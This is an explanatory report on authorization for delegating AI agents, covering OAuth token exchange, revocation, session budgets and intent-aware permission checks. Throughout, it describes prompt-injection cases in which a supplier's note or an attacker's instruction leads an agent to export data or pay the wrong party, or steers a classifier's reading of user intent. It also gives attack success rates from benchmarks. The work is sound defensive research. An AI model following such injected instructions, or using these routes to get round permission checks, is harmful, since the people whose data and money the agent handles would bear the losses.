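Many companies already run an OAuth authorization server, which issues tokens, and could use it for delegation. OAuth Token Exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020, lets a program send the server one token and receive another. The orchestrator could exchange its token for one with only the invoices.read and ledger.read permissions, and the server would enforce the reduction.

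The new token can also record who is acting for whom in a field called "act", which can contain another "act" field for the previous party, and so on along the chain. This record does not limit the token's permissions. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that the standard does not define how permissions should shrink at each delegation. A server could follow the standard and still give the subagent a token with all five permissions.

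Companies have to add the narrowing themselves. Red Hat's demonstration uses nested "act" fields, but a separate policy engine narrows permissions to those that everyone in the chain has. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a field with a verifiable record of each delegation, intended to prevent agents from gaining permissions along the way.

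Token exchange requires a request to the server at every delegation. Niyikiza considers this poorly suited to agents that make calls in rapid succession, work across organizations or have unreliable connections. The invoice task involves only two delegations inside one company, so the delay would hardly matter. The company could also use the server to refuse the next delegation after the manager has cancelled the task.

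### Expiry and revocation

If the manager cancels the task at 10:03, the reader can still use Niyikiza's tokens to fetch invoices until 10:10, because the invoice store checks the chain but not whether the task still exists. The draft deliberately relies on short lifetimes and leaves the revocation of individual tokens to a later document. A ten-minute lifetime limits the damage reasonably well. The March version recommends a maximum of 90 days, although it advises much shorter lifetimes in practice.

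To stop the reader sooner, the invoice store has to consult a record that can change. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) keeps delegations in a graph of users, agents and resources, which the authorization system consults whenever an agent makes a request. A delegation can also have conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or applying only inside the company's network. If the manager withdraws her delegation to the orchestrator, the next check finds no path from her to the reader. But every call now depends on the system that holds the graph.

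Withdrawing a delegation can affect other people's work. If a colleague is using the same reader for a different task, cancelling the manager's task should not stop the colleague's. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that handles this by keeping an agent's access as long as at least one independent chain of delegations still leads to that agent.

Revocation also cannot undo what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang distinguish several stages. Revoking access to the invoice store prevents new reads but leaves the copies the subagent has already made. Revoking an agent's token does not cancel a request the agent has already submitted, so the service carrying out the request has to cooperate to stop it. If the summary has already reached Priya, changing permissions will not retrieve it.

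### Two purchases

Even if each token in a chain is narrower than its parent, the agents together can exceed what the user allowed. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent is allowed to buy one item. It delegates to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Neither has more authority than its parent or exceeds its own limit, but together they can buy two items.

Agents that share a purchase limit can exceed it if they only check the remaining count before buying. If one purchase remains, agents A and B could both check the count before either buys, and both would then buy. Zhou and Zhang prevent this by checking the count and reserving the purchase in one indivisible step. Once A has reserved the last purchase, B finds none left.

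Offline verification alone cannot enforce a limit of one purchase shared by A and B, because whether B may buy depends on what A has done, and B's token doesn't record that. The delegating agent could divide the allowance beforehand by giving A one purchase and B none. But if A found the item out of stock, B could not buy it elsewhere until someone transferred the allowance to B.

Retries can exceed the limit too. If A's request times out, the shop may or may not have completed the order. An ordinary program would repeat the request with the same identifier, so the shop could recognize the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may instead make a new plan, perhaps with different arguments or a different tool, so the second attempt no longer looks like the first. They recommend recording the uncertain purchase and not treating the item as still available until the shop confirms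 what happened.

### Session history and budgets

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (August 2026) describes a gateway outside the model that keeps a signed record for the whole session. The record covers what each agent may do and what the agents have done so far. At each delegation, the gateway intersects the permitted resources, actions and classes of data. It takes the union of the lists of forbidden action pairs, so a subagent inherits every prohibition and may receive more.

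The system also sets budgets for things such as irreversible actions and the length of the chain. A subagent inherits its parent's usage, so an orchestrator that has exhausted its budget can't get a new one by starting a subagent. Inheritance alone would not solve the two-purchases problem, because two subagents could each start with the same unused amount. The gateway has to count their actions together and admit them one at a time. Muruaga's proof about forbidden combinations also assumes that the gateway handles concurrent requests one at a time.

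One of the budgets limits how much damage an agent could do. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1, and an agent can't use resources that score above its ceiling. By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each delegation. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a shared team document has 0.40 and a customer's personal record has 0.72. If the orchestrator's ceiling were 1, its subagent's would be 0.7, which rules out the customer record but not the document. The next subagent's ceiling would be 0.49. The company has to set the scores, and the 30% reduction doesn't depend on what the subtask needs.

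The forbidden pairs address a gap that narrowing leaves open. In the invoice example, the company could forbid any session from both reading the ledger and sending mail outside the company. The orchestrator could still read the ledger and write to Priya, a colleague. If a supplier's note led it to try mailing the ledger to an outside address, the gateway would refuse, even if a subagent had read the ledger. Rules can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading confidential data, writing it to a file and then sending the file to someone internally.

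Muruaga tested the system on collections of simulated tasks with planted attacks. One of them, AgentDojo, covers office work, banking, travel and team chat, and provided 609 combinations of a task and an attack. In these, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the model's first legitimate call, so the result did not depend on whether the attack would have led the model to make that call. In another collection, InjecAgent, he tested whether the system would block the attacker's call in 1,054 prepared cases.

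| Attack | Success without the system | Success with the system |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: deleting or destroying | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The method stops helping in the last row. Many of these attacks need only one call, which the agent has permission to make, so there is no combination to forbid. The 0% success rate for data theft in InjecAgent depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed a single pair, 39.9% of those attacks succeeded.

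The system also prevented some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person could approve calls the gateway had held for review, and 13.9 points fewer when nobody could. The completion rate for office tasks fell from 96.2% to 86.7% with approval and to 81.5% without it. The checks took well under a millisecond, so the loss came from refused calls, not delay.

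These results provide little evidence about narrowing itself. The AgentDojo and InjecAgent figures mainly reflect the forbidden combinations and a separate check against the declared task. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and all produced the expected outcome. That is good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but it doesn't show how much harm smaller permissions prevent in real use. Muruaga also designed the adaptive attacks himself, and one succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another, because the history resets each session.

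### Many sets satisfy the rule

The orchestrator could pass on any of the 32 subsets of its five permissions, from none to all five, and still satisfy the attenuation rule. Niyikiza advises against issuing a child token with exactly the same authority as its parent and suggests that services may log such tokens as anomalous, but a chain containing one is still valid.

A small set of permissions can also be wrong for the task. Suppose the supplier's note leads the orchestrator to start a subagent with ledger.export and mail.send. These are two of the five permissions, the same number as invoices.read and ledger.read. Every signature would be genuine, and every check against the parent's permissions would pass. To catch the mistake, a program would have to compare the permissions with the task and work out that listing March invoices does not require mailing the ledger to anyone.

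## How does an intent-aware check differ from a static one?

Suppose the company has not narrowed the subagent's permissions, so the subagent uses the assistant's ledger token, which has ledger.export in its scope. While listing the March invoices, the subagent tries to export the whole year's ledger. A static check finds ledger.export in the token's scope and allows the call. An intent-aware check also compares the call with the request, which was to list the March invoices that have no ledger entry. That doesn't require exporting the whole year's entries, so the check blocks the call.

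You can tell which kind of check a system uses by changing only the request and keeping the call and the credential the same. If the manager had asked for a copy of the year's ledger for the auditors, the static check would have returned the same result as before, but the intent-aware check could have allowed the export because it fit the request.

A static check is easier to predict, since anyone who has the token and the rules can work out the result in advance. An intent-aware check also needs a record of what the manager asked for, in a form that a program can compare with a call. A person or a language model can prepare that record.

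### Roles, attributes and scopes

Most access control in companies is static. Role-based access control gives each user or program the permissions of its role, such as "finance assistant". Attribute-based access control evaluates facts about the requester, the data, the operation and the circumstances, so it could allow exports only during office hours. Surapani and colleagues also describe relationship-based access control, which bases permissions on relationships such as owning a file or belonging to a team. Access decisions can change from one hour to the next, but they don't depend on what the manager asked for today.

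OAuth scopes are static too. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as email.send does not specify the recipient or the task, and files.read does not specify which documents are relevant or when the task ends. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token carry structured details of a single transaction, such as an export of the March ledger, but someone still has to turn the manager's instruction into those details.

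Muruaga's rules about session history are static in the same sense. A rule against mailing outsiders after reading the ledger applies no matter what the manager requested.

Attribute-based control can be static or intent-aware. It is intent-aware if one of the attributes describes how the call relates to the request.

### Templates for kinds of task

A company can make permissions depend on the task without using a model to interpret anything. Someone writes a template for each kind of task, listing the permissions that task needs. When a task of that kind starts, the application grants those permissions, and each later check is a simple lookup.

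OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, can carry out such checks. Its developer guide, *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, describes a setup in which tasks can hold permissions much as users can, and agents start with none. At the start of a task, the application writes a record for each tool that the task may call. A record can cover a whole tool or a single target, so a task might be allowed to post to any Slack channel or to only one. Records can also expire, for example after ten minutes or two calls. OpenFGA can check that the calling agent is the one assigned to the task, which prevents other agents from using the task's permissions. When the task ends, the application deletes the records.

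A template for reconciling invoices might contain invoices.read and ledger.read, with a blank for the month. The application would fill in "March", and the subagent's attempt to export the year's ledger would fail because no record allows it. OpenFGA lets developers either share the parent's task with a subagent or create a new task with fewer permissions, which is task narrowing.

The guide leaves the choice of permissions to the developer and describes mapping user intent to permissions as an active area of research. Templates suit work that a company does often, since a person can review each one before anyone uses it, but they are less useful for unusual requests. They also can't easily handle the supplier whose invoices entered the ledger in batches, because either every reconciliation gets ledger.export or none does. A person or program must still recognize that "find out why the March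 invoices do not match the ledger" is a reconciliation.

Users can also weaken the arrangement. OpenFGA lets an application extend a permission to all tasks in a session or, if the user chooses "always allow", to all of an agent's tasks. The permission is then static again. A second guide, OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals*, recommends keeping general limits on an agent even when each task has its own permissions. Those limits would prevent a badly written template from giving the assistant something the company never wants it to have.

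### One policy per task, or one judgment per call

When requests vary too much for templates, a model can write the list of permissions. *Intent, Not Just Permissions*, published by Auth0, which sells authorization services, describes such a planning step. Before the agent starts, the application gives a model the user's request and the tool descriptions, and asks which tools the request needs. For "schedule a meeting with the design team", the model returns only the tool for creating calendar events. The application records that permission, and if the agent later tries to send a Slack message, the check blocks it. The model interprets the request only once, and each later check looks up the recorded permissions.

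A model can instead judge each call as it arrives. In *ToolFence* (2026), a model receives the user's authenticated request and one proposed call, and judges whether the request justifies the call. Each argument of the call has a label showing whether it came from the user, a tool or the agent's own model. A value from a tool counts as support only if the user asked the agent to get it from that tool, and the judge refuses the call when it is uncertain. Judging calls as they arrive lets a system take account of what the agent has learned. If a search returned only totals, for example, the system could then allow an export of the March batches, whereas a list fixed at the start could not respond to the search result.

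The disadvantage is that a model can give different answers to the same question. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, gave a model 50 authorization questions 20 times each, with identical inputs. It returned the same verdict in all 20 runs for only 32% of them. In their own system, the model doesn't issue the verdict. It answers five fixed questions about each call:

- Does the user want an action or only a conversation?
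- Is the user's goal clear?
- Could the call do irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the request justify the arguments?

A fixed list of rules then converts the five answers into a verdict. This raised the share of questions with 20 identical verdicts to 42%, but most questions still got inconsistent verdicts. All five answers were identical in every run for only 6% of questions, so the rules sometimes gave the same verdict even when the answers varied. The main gain is that a reviewer can see which answer caused a refusal.

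Their example shows why the arguments need to be checked separately from the tool. Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500. While looking through Alice's transactions, the agent finds a note from an attacker, Eve, telling it to send her $1,500. Both payments use the tool that Alice's request requires, so a rule about the tool can't distinguish them. But her request doesn't justify paying Eve, so the system refuses that call and tells the agent why. The agent can still pay Bob.

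Ma and colleagues ran 7,545 simulated attack cases with the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7, and by their own audit none led to a malicious call. The agent completed 54% of the users' tasks, compared with 63% without the system. The loss was larger on open-ended tasks such as work on GitHub, where completion fell from 54% to 30%.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares argument values, such as recipients, with the user's intent. Legitimate tasks succeeded 46.7% of the time without confirmation from a person and 93.3% with it. The researchers supplied the correct intent themselves, so the results are limited evidence of how well a system would perform if it had to infer that intent.

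| Kind of check | What people write beforehand | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Role, attribute or scope | Permissions that apply to every task | Nothing |
| Task template | Permissions for each kind of task | At most, which template to use |
| Policy derived once per task | General limits | The permissions for this task |
| Judgment on every call | General limits and perhaps fixed rules | Whether to allow the call, or facts about it |

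### The intent certificate

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) combines a policy for the current request with a check on the contents of each call. Zhu and Wang built the system on OpenPort, their earlier gateway design, which enforces static permissions and holds risky changes for review.

They define intent by what a program can enforce, not by the user's state of mind. Expressed intent is the request as the user put it in a trusted message. Inferred intent is a program's interpretation of that request. Authorized intent is the part of the interpretation that static policy permits. Suppose the program takes the manager's request for an explanation and a summary to include correcting the ledger. The correction is part of the inferred intent but not of the expressed intent. If the company has not given the assistant ledger.write, the correction is not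 part of the authorized intent either.

The gateway stores the interpretation in an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what the request allows. Zhu and Wang recommend a separate certificate for each step of a compound request. The manager's request would need one for comparing the records and another for sending the summary to Priya. For the comparison, the certificate might look like this:

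| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier and request hash | A name for the certificate and a fingerprint of the manager's message |
| Bindings | The manager, the assistant and its key, the company, the session and the message |
| Allowed actions | Read, summarize |
| Denied actions | Create, update, delete, export, administer |
| Resource bounds | Invoices and ledger entries from March |
| Effect bounds | No changes and no export |
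| Confidence | 0.9 |
| Most permissive outcome | Execute |
| Lifetime | 10:00 to 10:10, unless revoked |
| Source | The rules, model or person that interpreted the request |
| Versions | The static policy, the tool list and the method of standardizing the request |
| Audit digest | A fingerprint that connects the certificate with the log |

The bindings stop another user's agent from using the certificate, and the versions make it invalid if the company changes its policy or tools. The prototype does not yet include all of these bindings and versions.

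A certificate can be based only on an authenticated message from the user. Attachments, web pages, tool results and earlier model output may help the agent plan, but they cannot add to what the certificate allows. This rule is awkward for delegation because the orchestrator's model wrote the subtask "list the March invoices that have no ledger entry". The subagent's certificate therefore has to come from the manager's message instead of that sentence.

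### Hidden tools and checked arguments

The gateway first uses the certificate to shorten the list of tools that the agent's model receives. If V(static) is the set of tools that static policy makes visible and V(session) is the set left after applying the certificate, then

V(session) ⊆ V(static).

The export tool disappears from the subagent's list. If the subagent calls it by name anyway, the gateway rejects the call because the tool does not match the certificate.

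Hiding tools cannot catch every excessive call. The subagent needs the ledger's search tool, but could use it to read all twelve months. The gateway therefore also checks the contents of each call. Let C be the certificate, t the tool, x the arguments and e the gateway's estimate of the call's effect. The call is consistent with the certificate if

class(t) ⊆ allowed(C),

class(t) ∩ denied(C) = ∅,

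x is within the resource bounds of C, and e is within its effect bounds.

Here class(t) is the set of actions the tool performs, such as "read" or "export". A search of the March ledger meets all four conditions, but a search of the whole year falls outside the resource bounds. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, and the gateway blocks a call that would enter 2,350.

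A small test compared the two parts, separately and together, on twelve artificial tasks, seven of which were attacks or ambiguous requests. With only the shortened tool list, two of the seven led to unsafe executions. The check on contents alone prevented unsafe executions in all seven, but it left unneeded high-risk tools visible 33 times across the tasks. Using both eliminated the unsafe executions and removed the unneeded tools.

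Zhu and Wang also gave three language models 54 attack tasks each. Without the shortened tool list, the models proposed unsafe calls in 50% to 93% of the tasks, depending on the model. With it, they still did so in 44% to 70%, and the check on contents rejected those calls. Hiding tools helped, but the check on contents provided most of the protection in this test.

### Six outcomes

A refusal is often too strict, and immediate execution is sometimes too risky, so the gateway has six possible responses:

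| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deny | The gateway refuses the call |
| Clarify | The gateway asks what the user meant |
| Draft | The gateway saves the proposed change for review |
| Preflight | The gateway works out the effect first and ties later approval to that exact call |
| Confirm | The gateway waits for explicit approval |
| Execute | The call takes effect immediately |

If a call doesn't fit the certificate, the gateway may only deny it or request clarification. If it fits, the outcome depends on the risk and on the confidence of the classifier, the program that interprets the request. Low confidence leads to clarification, and medium confidence to a draft or a preflight. High-risk actions such as deletions and exports require confirmation regardless of confidence. Only a low-risk call with a high-confidence certificate can execute immediately. If the manager had asked for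 the year's ledger for the auditors, the gateway would still have held the export until she confirmed it.

The gateway also refuses or asks for clarification when a certificate is missing or expired. If it instead fell back on the token's full scope, an attacker could gain permissions by making the certificate invalid.

A draft does not change the ledger, but it stays in the system, takes up a reviewer's time and may contain misleading text. Zhu and Wang therefore count a draft as "unsafe accepted authority" when the request does not justify it, even if nobody executes it.

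### Two guarantees

The central rule of the design is that the policy for a session can never be more permissive than the static policy:

P(session) ⪯ P(static).

The gateway enforces this by requiring every call to pass both the static check and the check against the certificate, so a broad certificate cannot make up for a failed static check. If the classifier misclassified "list the invoices" as "delete the invoices", an assistant without permission to delete anything still could not delete them. This guarantee holds whatever the classifier outputs, as long as every call goes through the gateway.

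A guarantee that calls stay within the request needs two further conditions. First, the certificate must be faithful, meaning it allows nothing beyond what the request justifies. If the classifier leaves out "March", the gateway will approve a search of the whole year. Second, the gateway must set correct bounds on what each tool does. If the ledger's search tool marks every entry it returns as reviewed, but its description omits this, the gateway will treat the call as a read even though it changes the ledger. A high confidence score doesn't establish either condition, and if either fails, only the static guarantee remains.

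*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that saying a call follows a rule is a different kind of claim from saying it matches the user's intent. A system can predict whether a call will exceed a budget and later confirm whether it did, but no later event confirms in the same way what the user intended. The paper therefore objects to calling intent "verified", as Mastercard and Google do in their "Verifiable Intent" standard. It recommends reporting a pass or fail for rules and a separate, openly uncertain score for intent.

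The argument may go slightly too far, since the manager can look at an exported file and say she never wanted it. That is good evidence of her intent, but it comes too late for a gateway that has to decide before the export. The proposed separation fits Zhu and Wang's design well, because the static check gives a definite answer while the certificate depends on an interpretation.

### Tests of the prototype

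Zhu and Wang tested their prototype on tasks they wrote, and they also decided what each request justified. Their largest test without language models had 176 synthetic tasks, of which 102 were legitimate and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. When they supplied correct certificates, the share of attack or ambiguous tasks with an unsafe result fell from 100% to 0%.

This large improvement is on a measure that counted a task as unsafe if an unneeded high-risk tool was merely visible. The static version doesn't hide tools according to the request, so it was bound to do badly. Neither version executed an unsafe call. The test is good evidence that the gateway correctly applies a correct certificate, but weak evidence that certificates prevent harm.

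In a more realistic test, language models wrote the certificates and chose the calls. Three open-weight models each attempted 34 synthetic tasks three times, which gave 306 trials.

| Trials | Number | Executed or completed directly | Saved as drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and ambiguous requests | 198 | 0 unsafe calls | 40 unsafe drafts |
| Legitimate requests | 108 | 0 tasks | 36 drafts |

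The rate of unsafe accepted authority ranged from 9% for Llama-3.3-70B to 27% for Qwen3-Next-80B, and every case was an unexecuted draft. In 24 of the 40 cases, the call contained a larger amount than the user had requested, and the certificate had no limit or one too weak to stop it. In the other 16, a manipulated tool description led the model to propose creating a record, and the certificate was too loose to exclude this.

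The system executed nothing unsafe, but it also completed no legitimate task without review. A gateway that executed nothing would have had the same record. Of the 72 legitimate trials that produced no draft, 67 failed because the models made badly formed calls. The results also don't show how much the certificates added, because OpenPort already turns many risky changes into drafts and Zhu and Wang did not run the same models with the static gateway alone.

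A second, smaller test used 12 tasks modelled on public agent benchmarks. The 24 attack or ambiguous trials produced five unsafe drafts but no unsafe executions. Nine of the 12 legitimate trials ended in a draft, and again none finished without review.

The main weakness seems to be that the certificates are imprecise. In a separate test with 55 requests per model, the models identified the right kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases but the right resource limits in only 18% to 58%. In the invoice example, such a model would usually identify the action as reading but often fail to limit it to March. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so stronger ones might do better, but this test can't show by how much.

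Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials with stricter rules. A program converted different names for the same limit into a standard form, and the gateway rejected calls whose limits it could not establish. This eliminated all 40 unsafe drafts but also reduced the legitimate drafts from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after looking at the failures, so the rules may work less well on new tasks.

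### Text that steers the inferred intent

An intent-aware check gives attackers a second target. As well as the agent, they can try to mislead the program that works out what the user wants.

In an example from Auth0, an attacker adds an instruction to a user's request to schedule a meeting, telling the agent to forward all customer contacts to an outside address. Auth0 acknowledges that injected text can make the user's intent seem wider than it was, but replies that the enforcement check sets the boundary regardless of how the permissions were chosen. This reply is too weak for Auth0's own example. If the planning step reads the added instruction, it may include the contacts and mail tools in the task's permissions, and the enforcement check will then allow both.

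A better reply, supported by Zhu and Wang's design, is that the check can only remove permissions. If the supplier's note leads the classifier to write a certificate that allows exports, the subagent still cannot do anything that static policy forbids. The attacker therefore gains nothing that was unavailable before the company added the check.

But the company wanted an intent-aware check because the static permissions were too broad for the task, and an attacker who controls the certificate can get those permissions back. With the assistant's five permissions, the attacker could export the ledger and mail it, unless the review of high-risk actions stops it. The reply is therefore less reassuring the broader the static policy is. A company might also grant broader static permissions once it has an intent-aware check, which would increase the damage from a misleading certificate.

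Keeping outside text away from the program that interprets the request helps, and Zhu and Wang do this by giving it only the user's message. In Ma and colleagues' system, two of the five questions likewise depend only on the user's request. To test whether the model could be steered, they gave it 95 malicious calls along with injected text that revealed the rules and told it how to answer. The text changed the answer about risk in the attacker's favour for 16.8% of the calls, but no call passed, because the model still recognized that the tools or arguments did not fit the request. This is encouraging evidence that steering is harder than the objection implies, though a determined attacker could try many more versions of the text.

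Separating the sources doesn't help if the user pastes outside text into the trusted message. The manager might copy a supplier's email into her request and add "please sort this out". The whole message would come from her account, and the classifier would have to distinguish her sentences from the supplier's.

An attacker may also want the check to remove permissions. Text that makes a clear request look ambiguous could cause the gateway to refuse the subagent's searches, so the manager would not get her list. Zhu and Wang also warn that an attacker could produce many plausible drafts to exhaust the reviewers. They recommend limiting the rate of drafts, but their tests did not include human reviewers.

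Finally, injected text can change the details of an action the user requested. The supplier's note could lead the assistant to leave that supplier's missing invoices out of the summary for Priya, while the tool and recipient would still match the manager's request. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* acknowledges that its system does not stop harmful content sent to an authorized destination. Zhu and Wang note that defending against attacks on the details of an authorized high-risk action requires tracking where the content came from, which the certificate alone does not do.

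## How well can a program work out which permissions a task needs?

A gateway can strictly enforce a list of permissions, but a person or program first has to write the right list. A program has to work out the permissions from a sentence such as "list the March invoices that have no ledger entry", which doesn't name any. Surapani and colleagues regard this translation as the unsolved problem, more than the format of the token that carries the permissions.

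The program can err in two directions, by granting permissions that the subagent doesn't need or by leaving out ones that it does.

### Excess and missing permissions

Let P be the orchestrator's permissions, N the permissions that the subtask needs, and S the set that the program proposes for the subagent. If |X| is the number of permissions in X, and X \ Y means those in X but not in Y, then

excess rate = |S \ N| / |P \ N|

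missing rate = |N \ S| / |N|.

The invoice subtask needs invoices.read and ledger.read. Suppose the program proposes ledger.read and mail.send. The proposal includes mail.send, one of the three permissions that the subtask doesn't need, so the excess rate is 1/3, or 33%. It omits invoices.read, one of the two that the subtask does need, so the missing rate is 1/2, or 50%.

These rates can mislead. Without invoices.read, the subagent cannot list a single invoice, even though its missing rate is only 50%. The share of tasks with nothing missing is more informative about useful work. The excess rate also shrinks as the list of possible permissions grows. If the orchestrator had a hundred permissions that the subtask did not need, granting mail.send would give an excess rate of only 1%, though the subagent could send just as much mail. Many researchers therefore report precision, the share of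 granted permissions that the task needs (1/2 here), along with recall, which is 1 minus the missing rate.

Leading models can withhold access that a task requires while granting access that it doesn't, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), which summarizes the results of *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* The latter paper presents 120 tasks in which a model must decide which files an agent may read, write or execute, and people reviewed the correct answers. Telling such a model to be more cautious would probably make it grant less unnecessary access but withhold more of the access that tasks require.

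### Finding out what a task needs

Both rates depend on N, which is hard to establish. The log of a successful run is a poor guide because, as *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out, it records what a subagent accessed but not what it needed. For example, a subagent might open the April invoices to be thorough and never use them.

*Aletheia* (2026) describes a more direct test for coding agents. A program runs a task with all the requested permissions, then runs it again with one permission removed. If the second result still passes the functional tests, the agent didn't need that permission.

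Removing one permission at a time can still give the wrong answer when two permissions can replace each other. If the subagent could find the missing entries either by searching the ledger or by reading an exported copy, it would succeed with either ledger.read or ledger.export removed, so both would look unnecessary even though it needs one of them.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) gives a real example of such alternatives from Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft's office services. Either of two permissions is enough for the task, each allows something the other doesn't, and Microsoft ranks them at the same level of privilege. A test that accepts only one of them would mark a program that chose the other as having an unnecessary permission and missing a necessary one, although its choice is just as good.

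### Policies for a single task

Two systems from 2025 established the approach of having a model write a policy for each task. In Conseca, by Tsai and Bagdasarian, a model uses only trusted context to write the policy when the task arrives. In Progent, by Shi and colleagues, a model writes a policy and can later tighten it, but the user must approve any expansion. Progent's policies are checked by a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

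Ma and colleagues summarize the results for Conseca and Progent. Conseca completed 60% of 20 tasks on Linux. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in AgentDojo and from 70.3% to 3.9% in Agent Security Bench.

In both systems, the quality of the policy depends on how accurately the model interprets the task. Several later systems rely less on the model and leave more of the decision to fixed programs.

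### Matching a task to tools by meaning

In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) use the authorization server that issues tokens to decide which permissions a task needs. A trusted proxy records the user's request before the agent receives it and forwards it to the server, so the agent can't invent a task to justify access to a tool. When the agent asks for a tool, the server compares that tool with the recorded request and issues a token only if they match.

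The researchers, who work at Cisco, tried two ways of comparing the requested tool with the task. In the first, a language model describes the ideal tool for the task. A second model converts this description and those of the real tools into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The server accepts the requested tool if it is the closest match and the similarity exceeds a threshold. In the second method, the server asks a language model whether the requested tool suits the task.

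To test them, El Helou and colleagues built a dataset called ASTRA. They collected the tools of 12 public MCP servers, picked sets of one, two or three tools from the same server, and had GPT-4o write three tasks for each set. They told the model to write realistic tasks that need the tools but don't ask for them directly. They paired each correct tool request with an incorrect one, which was for another tool from the same server in 80% of cases and for a tool from a different server in the rest.

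For tasks that needed one tool, similarity matching had an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.96 for asking GPT-4o directly. Similarity matching almost never accepted a wrong tool, but it rejected 45% of the right ones. Only asking GPT-4o directly could handle tasks that needed several tools. The researchers also tested this method on the public dataset Toucan. The table gives the method's accuracy and the error rates that follow from the reported precision and recall. The excess rate in the table is the share of incorrect requests that GPT-4o accepted.

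| Dataset | Tools needed | Accuracy | Excess rate | Missing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA | 1 | 0.96 | 7% | 1% |
| ASTRA | 2 | 0.86 | 10% | 18% |
| ASTRA | 3 | 0.72 | 13% | 43% |
| Toucan | 1 | 0.90 | 19% | 0% |
| Toucan | 2 | 0.82 | 23% | 12% |
| Toucan | 3 | 0.82 | 22% | 14% |

The outcome is worse for whole tasks, because one refusal can stop the work. If the matcher accepts each needed tool with a probability of 0.57 and its decisions are independent, it accepts every tool in only 0.57³, or about 19%, of tasks that need three. The other 81% is close to the cumulative false negative rate of 0.78 that El Helou and colleagues report for ASTRA tasks with three tools.

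They attribute the difference between the datasets to wording. Many Toucan tasks read like a list of actions, each pointing to a tool, while ASTRA tasks leave more to infer. The manager's request, "Find out why the March invoices do not match the ledger," is closer to ASTRA because it mentions neither searching nor comparing.

GPT-4o came out in 2024, so newer models may do better. *CAPMAS* (2026) reports a large improvement with a much smaller model trained for the purpose. On ASTRA and another dataset, the model retrieved a perfect set of permissions for about 91% of requests, in 17 milliseconds, and never selected more than 10 of 3,176 tools. But the training covered the tools' descriptions, so the result applies to a company that knows its list of permissions in advance. After adding a service, the company would have to retrain the model, which takes about 100 minutes.

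CAPMAS puts the selected permissions into macaroons, which stop later agents from widening them, but Zhou and Zhang note that the selection may still depend on a model. These matchers also choose whole tools without limiting their arguments.

### "Transfer $100 to Bob" and "transfer"

An agent asked to transfer $100 to Bob needs permission for only that transfer, but under OAuth the bank can usually grant only permission to transfer any amount to anyone. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe PAuth, a system that authorizes the specific operation, in *Beyond OAuth*. They argue that finer scopes would not solve the problem, because there are too many combinations of amount and recipient and some values do not exist until the work is under way.

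In one of their examples, the user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account, provided the balance is over $1,000. PAuth handles this as follows:

1. The user signs the text of the task, and a proxy sends it to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
3. A fixed procedure extracts the parts of the program that determine each call to the bank's own tools. From these, Chase derives a rule that expects a payment to Citi of one quarter of the balance that Citi reports, if that balance is over $1,000.
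4. Citi returns the balance, $1,200, with a signed record of which call produced it.
5. Chase verifies the signature, calculates $300, and accepts the transfer if the amount and the recipient match.

If an injected instruction changes the amount to $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user to confirm that exact payment. The model is used only in step 2 and has no access to web pages or tool results, so a note on an invoice cannot reach it.

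Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 95 of which cover the four areas of AgentDojo. They used GPT-4.1 for the translation and tried three other models on some of the tasks. After a correct run of each task, they issued calls that changed an amount or a recipient, used an unrelated tool, or skipped a condition. An OAuth permission for the tool would have let through every call that changed only details such as the amount or recipient.

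| Wording of the tasks | Tasks completed without asking the user | Deviating calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Refined | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

The refined wording supplies details that would otherwise have to be worked out. One original task asks the agent to invite a new colleague to a chat service and add her to "the necessary channels", with the details in someone's message. The refined version gives her name, her email address and the two channels. PAuth's agent may fill in such details, but the user then has to check them before signing. So the perfect score applies to users who know exactly what they want, or who read the agent's additions carefully.

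When PAuth stops a call, it asks the user about it instead of refusing it. Asking may not add much protection. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. PAuth's advantage is that it produces fewer prompts than a system that confirms every step. In the test, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls, and such a system would have asked the user about each one.

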